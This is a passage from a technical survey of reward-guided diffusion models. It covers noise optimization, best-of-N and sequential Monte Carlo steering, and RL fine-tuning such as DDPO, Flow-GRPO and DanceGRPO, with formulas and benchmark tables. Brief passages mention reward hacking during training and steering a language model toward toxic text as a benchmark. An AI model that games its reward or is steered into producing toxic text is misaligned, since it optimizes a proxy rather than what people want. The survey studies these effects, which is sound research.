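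In principle, one could sample the starting noise instead of optimizing it. Drawing x_T with probability proportional to its usual density times exp(r(G(x_T))/β) and then running the sampler gives exactly the tilted distribution. The hardness result still applies, so sampling such noise takes far too long in the worst case.

Optimizing the noise doesn't protect against a flawed reward either. Abdel Magid and colleagues used this procedure in the experiment that showed the effect of the HPS score's racial bias.

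Feng and colleagues compared their registers with direct noise optimization (DNO), a later method of this kind. When both targeted ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, their scores were close, 1.465 for the registers and 1.454 for DNO. When the target was HPSv3, DNO reached only 8.85, and on the larger FLUX.1-dev it scored 9.64, below the unguided model's 9.89. An optimizer that lowers its own objective has probably been set up badly or stopped too soon, so these figures are weak evidence about what noise optimization can achieve.

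### Memory and time per image

Feng and colleagues measured the cost of several kinds of guidance on one H800 graphics card, making images of 1024 × 1024 pixels in 42 steps. PAVRM and Diffusion Probe are two earlier reward models that read noisy images:

| Method | Peak memory (GiB) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance only | 16.9 | 2.99 |
| Decode each step, score with ImageReward | 27.3 | 12.32 |
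| PAVRM | 31.3 | 4.98 |
| Diffusion Probe | 34.3 | 7.85 |
| Registers | 17.6 | 5.38 |
| Registers, first 18 steps only | 17.6 | 4.00 |

Decoding and scoring an image at every step, which is closest to the standard algorithm, takes four times as long as ordinary sampling. Using the registers takes 1.8 times as long, and they need hardly any extra memory because they share the generator's network. For comparison, choosing among six candidates per step with DRM took 9.83 seconds instead of 2.88, at a smaller 512 × 512 pixels.

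Each update in noise optimization requires a full run of the sampler. Ten updates with a 42-step sampler take 420 forward and 420 backward passes through the network. Storing the intermediate results of a whole run also takes a lot of memory, unless the program recomputes them. *TFG-Flow* (2025) predicts that such methods will be slower than training-free guidance. One-step generators avoid most of this computation and memory use.

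The training-free methods save preparation work, which matters for a reward that someone will use only a few times. For a reward used on millions of images, training a model to read noisy images is soon worth the effort. The best argument for doing so is in the last row of the table, where guiding only the first 18 steps kept about 80 percent of the registers' gain in HPSv3. Most of the benefit therefore came from the noisiest part of the run, where the standard algorithm's gradient is least reliable.

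## Selecting among candidates during sampling

A reward can steer a diffusion model without a gradient. The sampler generates several candidates, scores them, and keeps those with higher rewards. Because this requires only the scores, the reward can be non-differentiable, such as an object detector's count or a person's rating.

### Keeping the best of N

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-reward output out of N, ends up at a distance from the base model that depends only on N. To see why, rank all possible outputs by reward, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. For the best of N samples, u has density N u^(N−1), so

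KL(best of N ‖ base) = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N

provided that no two outputs tie. This is 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 1.84 at N = 16. The quality of the reward doesn't enter the formula, so a worthless reward moves the output as far from the base model as a good one.

For large N the divergence is about log N − 1, so each additional nat of divergence takes 2.7 times as many samples. In the earlier Gaussian example, with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the best of 4 samples has a mean reward of 1.03, the best of 16 has 1.77, and reaching a mean reward of 4 takes nearly 20,000 samples.

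Best-of-N sampling is wasteful because it finishes every candidate before evaluating any of them. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that it also doesn't improve the average image, which matters to a service that shows users every image it generates.

### Copying and dropping particles

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the reward while the images are still noisy. It runs N particles together and moves computation from the unpromising ones to the promising ones:

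1. Start each particle from its own draw of pure noise.
2. Run the stochastic sampler on every particle for a number of steps.
3. Give each particle an intermediate reward r̂, usually the reward model's score for its predicted clean image.
4. Weight each particle by exp((r̂ now − r̂ at the last check)/β), then divide by the sum of the weights.
5. Draw N particles from the current set with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. Some particles get copied and others disappear.
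6. Go back to step 2 until the images are finished. The last check uses the true reward.

Suppose four particles reach the first check with intermediate rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. At β = 1, step 5 works out as follows:

| Intermediate reward | Weight | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.9 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 3% |

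The effective number of particles, 1/Σw², measures how evenly the weights w are spread. It is 2.5 here and would be 4 if the weights were equal. At β = 0.1, the best particle would get 99.995 percent of the weight, and the effective number would be about 1.

Step 4 uses the change in reward because earlier checks have already counted the rest. A particle whose reward stays at 2 gets no further advantage at the next check. As with the exact value function, the intermediate rewards cancel over a whole run and leave the target's weight, exp(r(x_0)/β). Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) found in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* that an algorithm in Uehara and colleagues' tutorial does not subtract the previous reward. The algorithm therefore counts the same reward again at every step and does not converge to the target, however many particles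 it uses.

### What many particles guarantee and a few do not

As the number of particles goes to infinity, the set of finished samples converges to the tilted target. Singhal and colleagues stress that this holds for any intermediate reward, as long as the weights along a run multiply to exp(r(x_0)/β). Scoring a blurry average therefore causes no error in the limit, whereas more computation does not remove the error in the gradient methods of the previous section. With few particles, though, a bad intermediate reward eliminates good candidates early, and later steps cannot recover them.

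When there are few particles, the finished images also tend to descend from only a few ancestors. Two draws in step 5 pick the same particle with probability Σw², which is 40 percent in the example. If the weights were this uneven at five checks in a row, a given pair of finished images would have a 92 percent chance of sharing an ancestor. Even with equal weights, the chance would be 76 percent, because drawing with replacement loses some particles by chance.

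Copies diverge only through the new noise the sampler adds, so copies made late end up nearly the same, and under a deterministic sampler they stay identical. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four particles and DDPM, the best image from SMC had an ImageReward score of 0.826, compared with 0.742 for best-of-4. With DDIM, SMC scored 0.636 and best-of-4 scored 0.682.

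### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman-Kac steering, after a formula that connects weighted random paths with differential equations. They tested it on the Stable Diffusion models of 2022 and 2023, with ImageReward as the reward, β = 0.1 and four particles. Each run had 100 stochastic steps and five checks.

Another method weights each particle by the highest intermediate reward it has reached so far, instead of by the change in reward. This gives particles extra weight, which makes selection harsher during sampling and is divided out at the last check. The method gave better GenEval results than weighting by the change in reward (0.616 against 0.578 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, averaged over the particles), but the particles were less diverse.

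The main results give the image with the highest reward out of the four:

| Model | Method | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | One sample | 0.448 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| SD 1.5 | One sample, fine-tuned | 0.467 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
| SD 1.5 | Best of 4 | 0.524 | 0.737 | 0.265 |
| SD 1.5 | Steered, 4 particles | 0.546 | 0.898 | 0.263 |
| SD 2.1 | One sample | 0.510 | 0.372 | 0.253 |
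| SD 2.1 | Best of 4 | 0.617 | 0.888 | 0.263 |
| SD 2.1 | Steered, 4 particles | 0.629 | 1.006 | 0.268 |
| SDXL | One sample | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| SDXL | One sample, fine-tuned | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| SDXL | Best of 4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |
| SDXL | Steered, 4 particles | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |

(The fine-tuned models learned from preference pairs through DPO, which a later section explains.)

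With steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) beat a single sample from SDXL (2.6 billion), fine-tuned or not, on GenEval and ImageReward, and took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.5. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the smaller model wins on prompt match and aesthetic quality. The claim about prompt match holds up because the steering did not use GenEval, but the claim about aesthetic quality rests on ImageReward, the score that the steering was raising. SDXL still scores higher on HPS, which the steering did not target, by 0.289 to 0.268.

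On every model tested, plain best-of-4 sampling accounts for more than three quarters of the rise in GenEval score from steering. The comparison with fine-tuning also favors steering, because it compares the best of four steered images with a single image from the fine-tuned model. A fairer reading is that combining the two approaches improves on either alone. Steering the fine-tuned SDXL raised its GenEval score from 0.581 to 0.676 and its HPS from 0.296 to 0.317, both higher than the scores for the steered original model.

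Selection compares well with following the gradient. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, gradient guidance with ImageReward took 20 seconds per image and reached an ImageReward score of 0.668, with GenEval almost unchanged at 0.45. Selecting among four particles without gradients took 8.1 seconds and reached 0.898 on ImageReward and 0.54 on GenEval. Combining the two methods took 55 seconds and raised ImageReward to 1.290, but GenEval only to 0.56.

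### How accurate the intermediate reward must be

A better intermediate reward can matter more than the rule for weighting. Singhal and colleagues steered an unconditional ImageNet model toward chosen classes with four particles. When they scored predicted clean images, the average probability of the intended class was 0.59 or 0.65, depending on the weighting rule. With a classifier trained on noisy images, it was 0.88 under both rules. (The classifier also supplied the gradient in this test, so the improvement isn't due to selection alone.)

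In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) study how accurate the intermediate reward must be. They write about language models that reason in T steps, but the weighting and copying are the same as here. The ideal intermediate reward is the value function V_t, for which exp(V_t/β) equals the average of exp(V_{t−1}/β) over the possible next steps. They measure an approximate reward's error by its largest violation of this equality, the Bellman error ε, so the two sides always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε.

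In the worst case, the number of operations any sampler needs to get reasonably close to the target grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With T = 100, this factor is 1.9 at ε = 0.01, about 570 at ε = 0.1 and about 500 billion at ε = 0.5. The boundary is therefore an error ε of around 1/T, below which Zhu and Lu prove that SMC needs only polynomial time.

An error of 1/T corresponds to a reward error of about β/T per step. With β = 0.1 and 100 steps, this is 0.001, while ImageReward scores run from −2 to 2. No existing reward model is close to that accurate on noisy images. Checking only five times raises the allowed error to about 0.02, but it also allows larger jumps in value between checks, and the required number of particles grows with the sixth power of the largest jump.

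The positive result also requires too many particles to be a practical guarantee. Suppose ε = 0.01, T = 100, the value never changes by more than a factor of 2 in one step, and we accept an error of 0.1 in total variation. The theorem then requires about 12 million particles. Four particles evidently help in practice, so typical cases must be much easier than the worst case.

Zhu and Lu also analyze a scheme that takes less compute. It follows a single particle, draws several candidates for its next state, and uses the intermediate reward to pick one. Zhang and colleagues did something similar, using DRM to choose among six candidates per step. If the choice follows the ideal weights, the total error is at most 2Tε. Drawing more candidates at each step can't remove this error, because they all rely on the same flawed scores. The remedy is to generate whole runs and accept or reject each one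 in a way that corrects the bias.

### Moving the particles in the right direction

All these methods draw candidates from the base model and use the reward only to select among them. If good images are rare, nearly all the particles may be poor before the first check, and one or two then get nearly all the weight. Twisted SMC changes the proposals by multiplying the probability of each possible next state by a function ψ_t that estimates how promising that state is, and it adjusts the weights to compensate. With the ideal choice, ψ_t = exp(V_t/β), every particle gets the same weight and copying becomes unnecessary.

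The trust-region method of Wang and colleagues learns ψ_t from the sampler's own runs. Training directly on runs weighted toward the target is unstable, because a few runs carry nearly all the weight at first. Each round therefore uses an intermediate distribution, the one closest to the target among those within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler. This only requires raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In the four-particle example, a power of 0.5 raises the effective number from 2.5 to 3.5. The method then fits a new ψ_t to the reweighted runs and repeats.

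Wang and colleagues report that their method scores better on their main objectives than other sampling-time methods with the same sampling budget, for both images and text. They also report a trade-off between quality and diversity. The method requires a training stage for each reward.

### Pulling particles instead of copying them

Kim and colleagues' Best-of-N Guidance needs no training and drops no particles. At several steps in the middle of the run, it finds the particle whose predicted clean image has the highest reward, x̂_best, and pulls every other particle i toward it by adding to its score

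α_t (x̂_best − x̂_i) / σ_t²

At full strength, this guidance replaces each particle's predicted clean image with the best particle's prediction. A guidance scale of 0.5 moves it halfway, so a pixel predicted at 0.2 moves to 0.5 if the best particle has 0.8 there. Each particle keeps its own noise and develops independently during the unguided steps.

Kim and colleagues relate this to the tilted target in the limit β → 0. Their formula for ordinary β counts another particle's image only to the extent that x_t could still become it. In the limit this condition disappears, so a half-formed dog facing left may be pulled toward one facing right. The method is better understood as a heuristic for raising the reward than as a way of sampling from the target.

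As a heuristic it works well on small models. These are averages over all four images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward:

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 |
| Universal guidance (gradient) | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 |
| LiDAR (extra lookahead samples) | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 8.1 |

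Universal guidance raised the reward while making the pictures match their prompts less often. Best-of-N Guidance improved both and added only about a second.

The evidence that it finds a better single image is thinner. Kim and colleagues compared the best image from their method with those from best-of-N and SMC, for two to four particles, and came first in 29 of 36 comparisons. Two thirds of these use ImageReward, which was also the reward, or the CLIP score. On SDXL, their method had the best GenEval score in only one of six cases. With two particles, the figures for SMC are identical to those for best-of-2 in every setup, so the SMC runs probably never copied anything. (A common rule copies only when the effective number falls below N/2, which can't happen with two particles.)

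The gains were also smaller in other settings. On the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, the GenEval score rose from 0.696 to 0.700 with four particles. With HPSv2 as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average image score improved clearly, but the best score among four images rose only from 0.287 to 0.288. None of these experiments included human ratings of which images people preferred.

### Putting classifier-free guidance on target

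Particles can also correct a sampler when there is no reward. Classifier-free guidance, as shown earlier, does not sample from its stated target, p(x)^(1−γ) p(x | c)^γ. In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) leave the guided sampler unchanged and give each particle a weight that tracks the accumulated discrepancy. Copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights moves the set toward the target.

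In the notation where noise of variance v is added without shrinking the image, each step increases the logarithm of the weight by

½ γ(γ − 1) ‖s_c − s_u‖² × (the drop in v)

where s_c and s_u are the conditional and unconditional scores. The sampler has already computed both, so the weight costs almost nothing. It undoes the effect in Jiang and Ma's formula, making outputs more common again where the two scores differ strongly along the path.

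In the earlier bell-curve example at γ = 3, the weight is exp(x²), which turns the deterministic sampler's density, exp(−2x²), into the target. But the squared weight, exp(2x²), cancels the density completely, so its average is infinite. The sampler rarely reaches the edges of the target, so the few particles it puts there have enormous weights. Resampling along the way with the stochastic sampler should help, because fresh noise can move particles back to the edges.

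Skreta and colleagues report that the correctors improve classifier-free guidance for text-to-image generation. But samples from the stated target need not always look better than those that uncorrected guidance produces by accident, and people chose the common guidance scales by looking at uncorrected images.

Mattar and Freedman (2026) extend the idea in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* to any combination of models, such as a mixture or a ratio, with an optional reward. They test it only on Gaussian examples and handwritten digits.

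### Steering text

Masked diffusion language models generate text by starting from a sequence of blanks and filling in tokens (words or parts of words) over many steps. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a gradient can't shift them slightly the way it can shift a pixel. Gradient methods therefore have to treat tokens as continuous quantities, which introduces error. Selection avoids this error because it only needs a score for each candidate.

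The standard test steers a model toward toxic text, which helps show what the model can be made to write and is hard because such text is rare. Singhal and colleagues used MDLM, a model with 170 million parameters. A toxicity classifier flagged 0.3 percent of its ordinary outputs. Best-of-8 raised this to 3.7 percent, and Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles raised it to 53.4 percent. Averaging exp(r) over several guesses at the finished text, instead of using one, raised it to 64.7 percent. A classifier not used for steering flagged 51.7 percent of the same texts, so some of the gain was specific to the one used for steering.

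Selecting during sampling improves on best-of-N much more here than it did for images, where the first four candidates usually included a good one. If only 3 texts in 1,000 are toxic, eight finished texts will seldom include one, so almost all the benefit comes from identifying and copying the promising drafts.

Chanchu and colleagues improve the proposals with nested SMC. For each of the N particles, their method draws M candidates for the next state, weights them by their estimated prospects relative to the particle's own, and keeps one at random according to those weights. The particle's new weight is the average of the M candidates' weights, which varies less than the weight of a single draw. Generating the candidates takes no extra runs of the diffusion model, but scoring them takes more calls to the reward model.

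With eight particles and eight candidates per particle, nested SMC raised the toxicity rate from 57 to 70 percent, or from 48 to 56 percent according to the separate classifier. Adding particles increased the rate more than adding candidates did. Going from four to eight particles raised plain SMC's rate from 25 to 57 percent, while the benefit of extra candidates leveled off at around eight to sixteen.

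The paper's results on fluency are less certain. With four particles, nested SMC reached a perplexity of 42.3 (lower means the text is more predictable to another language model), compared with 49.0 for plain SMC and 55.5 for best-of-N. The two comparison figures were probably copied from Singhal and colleagues instead of measured again, because they match to the decimal even though that paper used texts of 50 tokens and this one describes texts of 100.

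A variant called fully adapted nested SMC scores the candidates before deciding which particles to copy, so that copies of one particle can continue with different candidates. It made little difference on short texts. When the classifier judges 300 tokens at once, the outcome is hard to predict from an early draft. In that setting, plain SMC reached 29 percent, nested SMC 30 percent and the variant 47 percent.

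## Fine-tuning the model to raise a reward

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights once, whereas steering with a reward costs extra computation for every image. One run described below took 13 hours on eight graphics cards to bring Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a chosen PickScore. Feng and colleagues' registers would use about as much computing time steering 160,000 images. (The cards and models differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

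Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how they find the change to the weights that raises the reward, and only some include the KL penalty.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Suppose we want to make high-reward images more probable. The obstacle is that computing the probability of a finished image is intractable for a diffusion model. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by treating each denoising step as a decision. The stochastic sampler draws x_{t−1} from a bell curve whose mean comes from the network, so the probability of each step has a simple formula. The log-probability of a whole run is the sum over its steps, plus a term for the starting noise that doesn't depend on the weights θ. This gives

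∇_θ E[r(x_0, c)] = E[r(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

which follows from the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. The formula is called a policy gradient. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward can be anything that returns a number.

In the earlier pixel example, the stochastic step had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.50. If the sampler draws 0.80, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.80 − 0.45)/0.25 = 1.4. A reward of 1 for that run pushes the mean up toward 0.80, and a reward of −1 pushes it down with equal strength. A single run isn't enough to tell whether 0.80 was a good choice or a lucky one, so training averages over many runs.

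Black and colleagues call their method DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization. The formula requires runs from the current weights, which would allow only one update per batch of images. To make several updates per batch, DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It also clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1 to limit how far the weights move. If every update uses fresh runs, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out.

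The rewards in the DDPO experiments included the size of the compressed image file, the LAION aesthetic score, and the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image. DDPO did better than reward-weighted regression, an earlier method that trains the model on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss and gives high-reward images more weight. Black and colleagues attribute the earlier method's weaker results to its denoising loss, which only approximates the log-likelihood that the weighting scheme assumes.

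DPOK, from the same year, adds a KL penalty to a similar gradient. According to Black and colleagues, it used a single preference reward and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DDPO and DPOK become unstable on sets of more than roughly 100 prompts. Black and colleagues trained on up to 398 prompts at once, so the limit evidently depends on the setup.

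### Adding randomness to a flow model

Most newer image generators are flow-matching models with a deterministic sampler. Policy gradients don't work with this sampler because each step has only one possible outcome, so training has no alternatives to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by switching to a stochastic sampler that has the same distribution as the deterministic one at every noise level.

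Their models use x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + tε, where t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0. The network predicts the velocity v, an estimate of ε − x_0, which also gives the score:

∇ log p(x_t) = −(x_t + (1 − t) v) / t

A stochastic step of length h is then

x_{t−h} = x_t − h v + (h g_t²/2) ∇ log p(x_t) + g_t √h z

The first two terms are the deterministic step. The fresh noise z spreads the samples out, and the score term pulls them back just enough to keep the overall distribution unchanged. Liu and colleagues set g_t = a√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7. Learning was slow at a = 0.1. With far too much noise, the images were ruined and training failed.

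The second ingredient, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), comes from language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images and replaces each reward by its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The policy gradient then uses A_i in place of the reward. Subtracting the mean replaces the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards with their average, so the images for a hard prompt don't all count as failures.

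Dividing by the standard deviation gives a prompt whose images score between 0.50 and 0.52 as strong a training signal as one whose images score between 0 and 1. If the KL penalty has a fixed strength β, its strength in the original reward units is roughly β times the standard deviation. The target distribution therefore balances reward against the penalty differently for each prompt, and the reward model's small errors matter most on prompts whose images have nearly equal scores.

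DanceGRPO uses the same combination but starts all images for a prompt from the same noise, because separate starting noises made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. It also trains on only some of the denoising steps and leaves out the KL penalty by default. When there are several rewards, Xue and colleagues add up the advantages rather than the raw rewards, which may be on different scales.

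### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 A800 graphics cards, with 24 images per group at 512 × 512 pixels. They used 40 denoising steps in testing but only 10 in training, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but training depends only on which images in a group are better.

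They ran separate experiments with GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore as the reward. The last three columns show scores that were not training rewards, measured on a separate set of prompts:

| Reward | KL penalty | Reward before | Reward after | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
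| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

(DeQA measures visible defects such as distortion and damaged texture. Higher is better.)

The KL penalty slowed training but hardly lowered the final reward. Without the penalty, the models trained on GenEval and text accuracy produced much worse pictures. The model trained on PickScore kept its quality scores, but its pictures lost most of their variety.

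The GenEval result is less impressive than it looks, because the same automatic checker supplied both the reward and the final score. Two other tests are more informative. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724. After training on prompts with two to four objects, the model's accuracy on prompts with five or six rose from 13 to 48 percent, so it had learned something general about counting but still failed on more than half of those prompts.

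Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on 32 H800 cards with more than 10,000 prompts:

| FLUX trained on | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX with HPSv2.1 as the only reward made it follow prompts less well, and Xue and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as "oily". The same reward raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much weaker model, from 0.421 to 0.521. A preference reward may improve prompt following in models that often fail at it and worsen it in models that already do it well.

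Xue and colleagues found that leaving out the KL penalty made little difference, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. But FLUX's images came to match their prompts less well, which is the kind of damage that the penalty limited in Flow-GRPO, and adding the CLIP score may have partly replaced the penalty.

### Which steps deserve the credit

The reward arrives only after the last step, and GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes. If a run makes a good composition and then ruins the details, training discourages the steps that made the composition as well as those that ruined the details. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls this a severe credit-assignment problem.

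Two 2026 papers argue that copying the final reward to every step creates a mismatch that encourages reward hacking. The problem is variance, because the gradient for one step is multiplied by a reward that depends partly on chance in all the other steps. The policy gradient above is still exact, even though it uses the final reward at every step.

The Gaussian example with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x suggests that the earliest steps have little effect on the reward. Given x_t, the expected reward is α_t x_t, which has a variance of α_t², while the final reward has a variance of 1. By the time α_t reaches 0.1, the stochastic sampler has determined only 1 percent of the variance in the reward. Training on the steps before that point adds a lot of noise to the gradient and little information.

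Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, propose AdaScope, which trains only on a middle range of steps. It scores the predicted clean image along the way, starts training when changes in the CLIP score level off, and stops when gains in the reward level off. On average, the range ran from step 5 to step 32. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with simple animal prompts and eight H20 cards:

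| Method | Steps trained | Minutes per batch | Hours to reach PickScore 22 | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | All | 4.55 | 13.2 | 0.99 | 0.624 |
| DDPO | Middle | 2.65 | 5.37 | 1.03 | 0.679 |
| DPOK | All | 5.63 | 14.0 | 0.92 | 0.639 |
| DPOK | Middle | 3.71 | 6.76 | 0.93 | 0.651 |

(LPIPS here compares the generated images with one another, so higher means more variety.)

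DDPO reached the target in 59 percent less time. Each batch took less time, and the model also learned more from each one, so the number of batches fell from about 174 to 122. DPOK took 52 percent less time, and two other methods took about 44 percent less. Quality improved less consistently. When one of those two methods trained on the aesthetic score, its ImageReward score fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

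The results support skipping some steps, but the best range probably depends on the reward and the prompts. The early steps that AdaScope skips could matter more for a prompt with several objects in set positions than for a picture of one animal, which needs little composition.

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the steps but gives them different goals. Its method, SGPO, rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise, middle steps for exploring and raising the preference reward, and late steps for converging. The paper reports average gains of about 27 percent in reward scores and 8.5 percent in diversity. However, the early reward is proportional to ‖x_t − x_T‖², which has nothing to do with the prompt or with what people like. Adding it changes what the model is trained to produce, whereas choosing better weights for the original reward would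 only reduce the noise in training.

### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

If the reward is differentiable, the model can be trained more directly. The finished image is a function of the network's weights, so one can backpropagate from the reward through the denoising steps to the weights. The reward's gradient gives a direction in which to change each pixel, rather than a single number for the whole image.

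Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, show that GRPO is in effect a noisy estimate of this gradient. GRPO moves the network's output according to the average of each sample's fresh noise ε multiplied by its advantage. By an identity due to Stein,

E[r(x + nε) ε] = n E[∇r(x + nε)]

so random trials recover the reward's gradient without anyone computing it. The price is variance. For a linear reward in d dimensions, the squared error of an average over N trials is about d/N times the squared length of the true gradient. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents a 512 × 512 image with 65,536 numbers, so with 24 trials the error is about 50 times as long as the gradient itself. Only averaging over many prompts, steps and updates makes the method work.

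Backpropagation avoids this noise but has to pass through a long chain of steps. Besides the memory this takes, the gradient can grow or vanish along the way. If each step multiplied it by 1.1, 50 steps would multiply it by 117. At 0.9 per step, only half a percent would remain. The main methods therefore shorten the chain:

- **ReFL**, from Xu and colleagues' ImageReward paper, runs the sampler without tracking gradients to a random late step. It then jumps to the predicted clean image, scores it, and backpropagates through that one prediction.
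- **DRaFT** (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) finishes the image but can limit backpropagation to the last K steps, where K can be as small as 1.
- **AlignProp** (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of final steps at random. To save memory, it trains only small matrices added to the network and recomputes intermediate results when it needs them.

A shortened chain leaves out the effect of the early steps on the reward, and those steps largely decide the composition. All steps share the same weights, so the early ones still change during training, but the gradient doesn't account for how those changes affect the image. AdaScope does nearly the opposite, leaving out the last steps because training on them tends to overfit fine details.

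Xue and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion, training separately on each of two rewards:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

(The next section explains DPO.)

ReFL came close to DanceGRPO despite its short chain. Each column shows the reward the model trained on, so the table measures how well each method optimizes a reward and doesn't show which makes better pictures. Of the reward-based methods here, only DDPO and DanceGRPO would work with rewards that aren't differentiable, such as GenEval's object checks.

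### Why the sampler's noise matters

Even with the KL penalty and unlimited training, none of these methods is guaranteed to reach the tilted distribution. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning as a problem in stochastic control, the theory of how to steer random processes optimally, and identifies what these methods are missing.

With the usual penalty on each denoising step, the best possible model for a given starting noise x_T produces runs with probability

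p(run | x_T) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T)

where Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's runs from that starting noise. Training can change the steps but not how often each starting noise occurs. If some starting noises lead mostly to bad images, the tilted distribution would use them less often, but the trained model still uses them just as much. The problem disappears if the base sampler's output is independent of its starting noise, because Z is then the same for every x_T. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a noise schedule memoryless.

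In the Gaussian example with r(x) = x and β = 0.5, the target has a mean of 2. Suppose the sampler adds a fraction f of the variance that DDPM would add. With small steps, the correlation between starting noise and output is α_T^f, and the best trained model has a mean of 2(1 − α_T^{2f}). With the 2020 paper's settings, full noise (f = 1) gives a correlation under 0.01 and a mean of 2.00, while a quarter of the noise gives a correlation of 0.28 and a mean of 1.84. With no noise, the correlation is 1, and the mean stays at 0 because any change to a deterministic step has an infinite KL divergence.

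Full noise during training also matters if the model is later used with the deterministic sampler. Under full noise, the optimal correction to the score is the exact guidance term ∇V_t/β, so every sampler that uses the corrected score produces the same distribution. With less noise, the optimal correction is different, and the samplers no longer agree. For a flow model, whose α_T is exactly zero, training with a quarter of the noise still gives a mean of 2 under the sampler used in training. With the same weights, the deterministic sampler gives a mean of 3.2, and its distribution is 5.1 nats from the base model instead of 2 nats.

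This could affect Flow-GRPO. According to Zheng and colleagues, full noise corresponds to a = √2 in its formula, so setting a = 0.7, as Flow-GRPO does, adds about a quarter of the full variance. Liu and colleagues then generate images from the trained model with the deterministic sampler. The model may therefore move further from the base than its KL penalty suggests. The size of the effect on images is unclear because real training uses large steps and stops before the optimum.

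Adjoint Matching trains the network in four steps:

1. Generate images with the current model and full noise.
2. Compute the reward's gradient at each finished image.
3. Carry this gradient back along the run, using the base model's derivatives, to get a vector a_t at each noise level. (This vector is the adjoint.)
4. Train the network with squared error so that its correction to the base score matches a_t/β.

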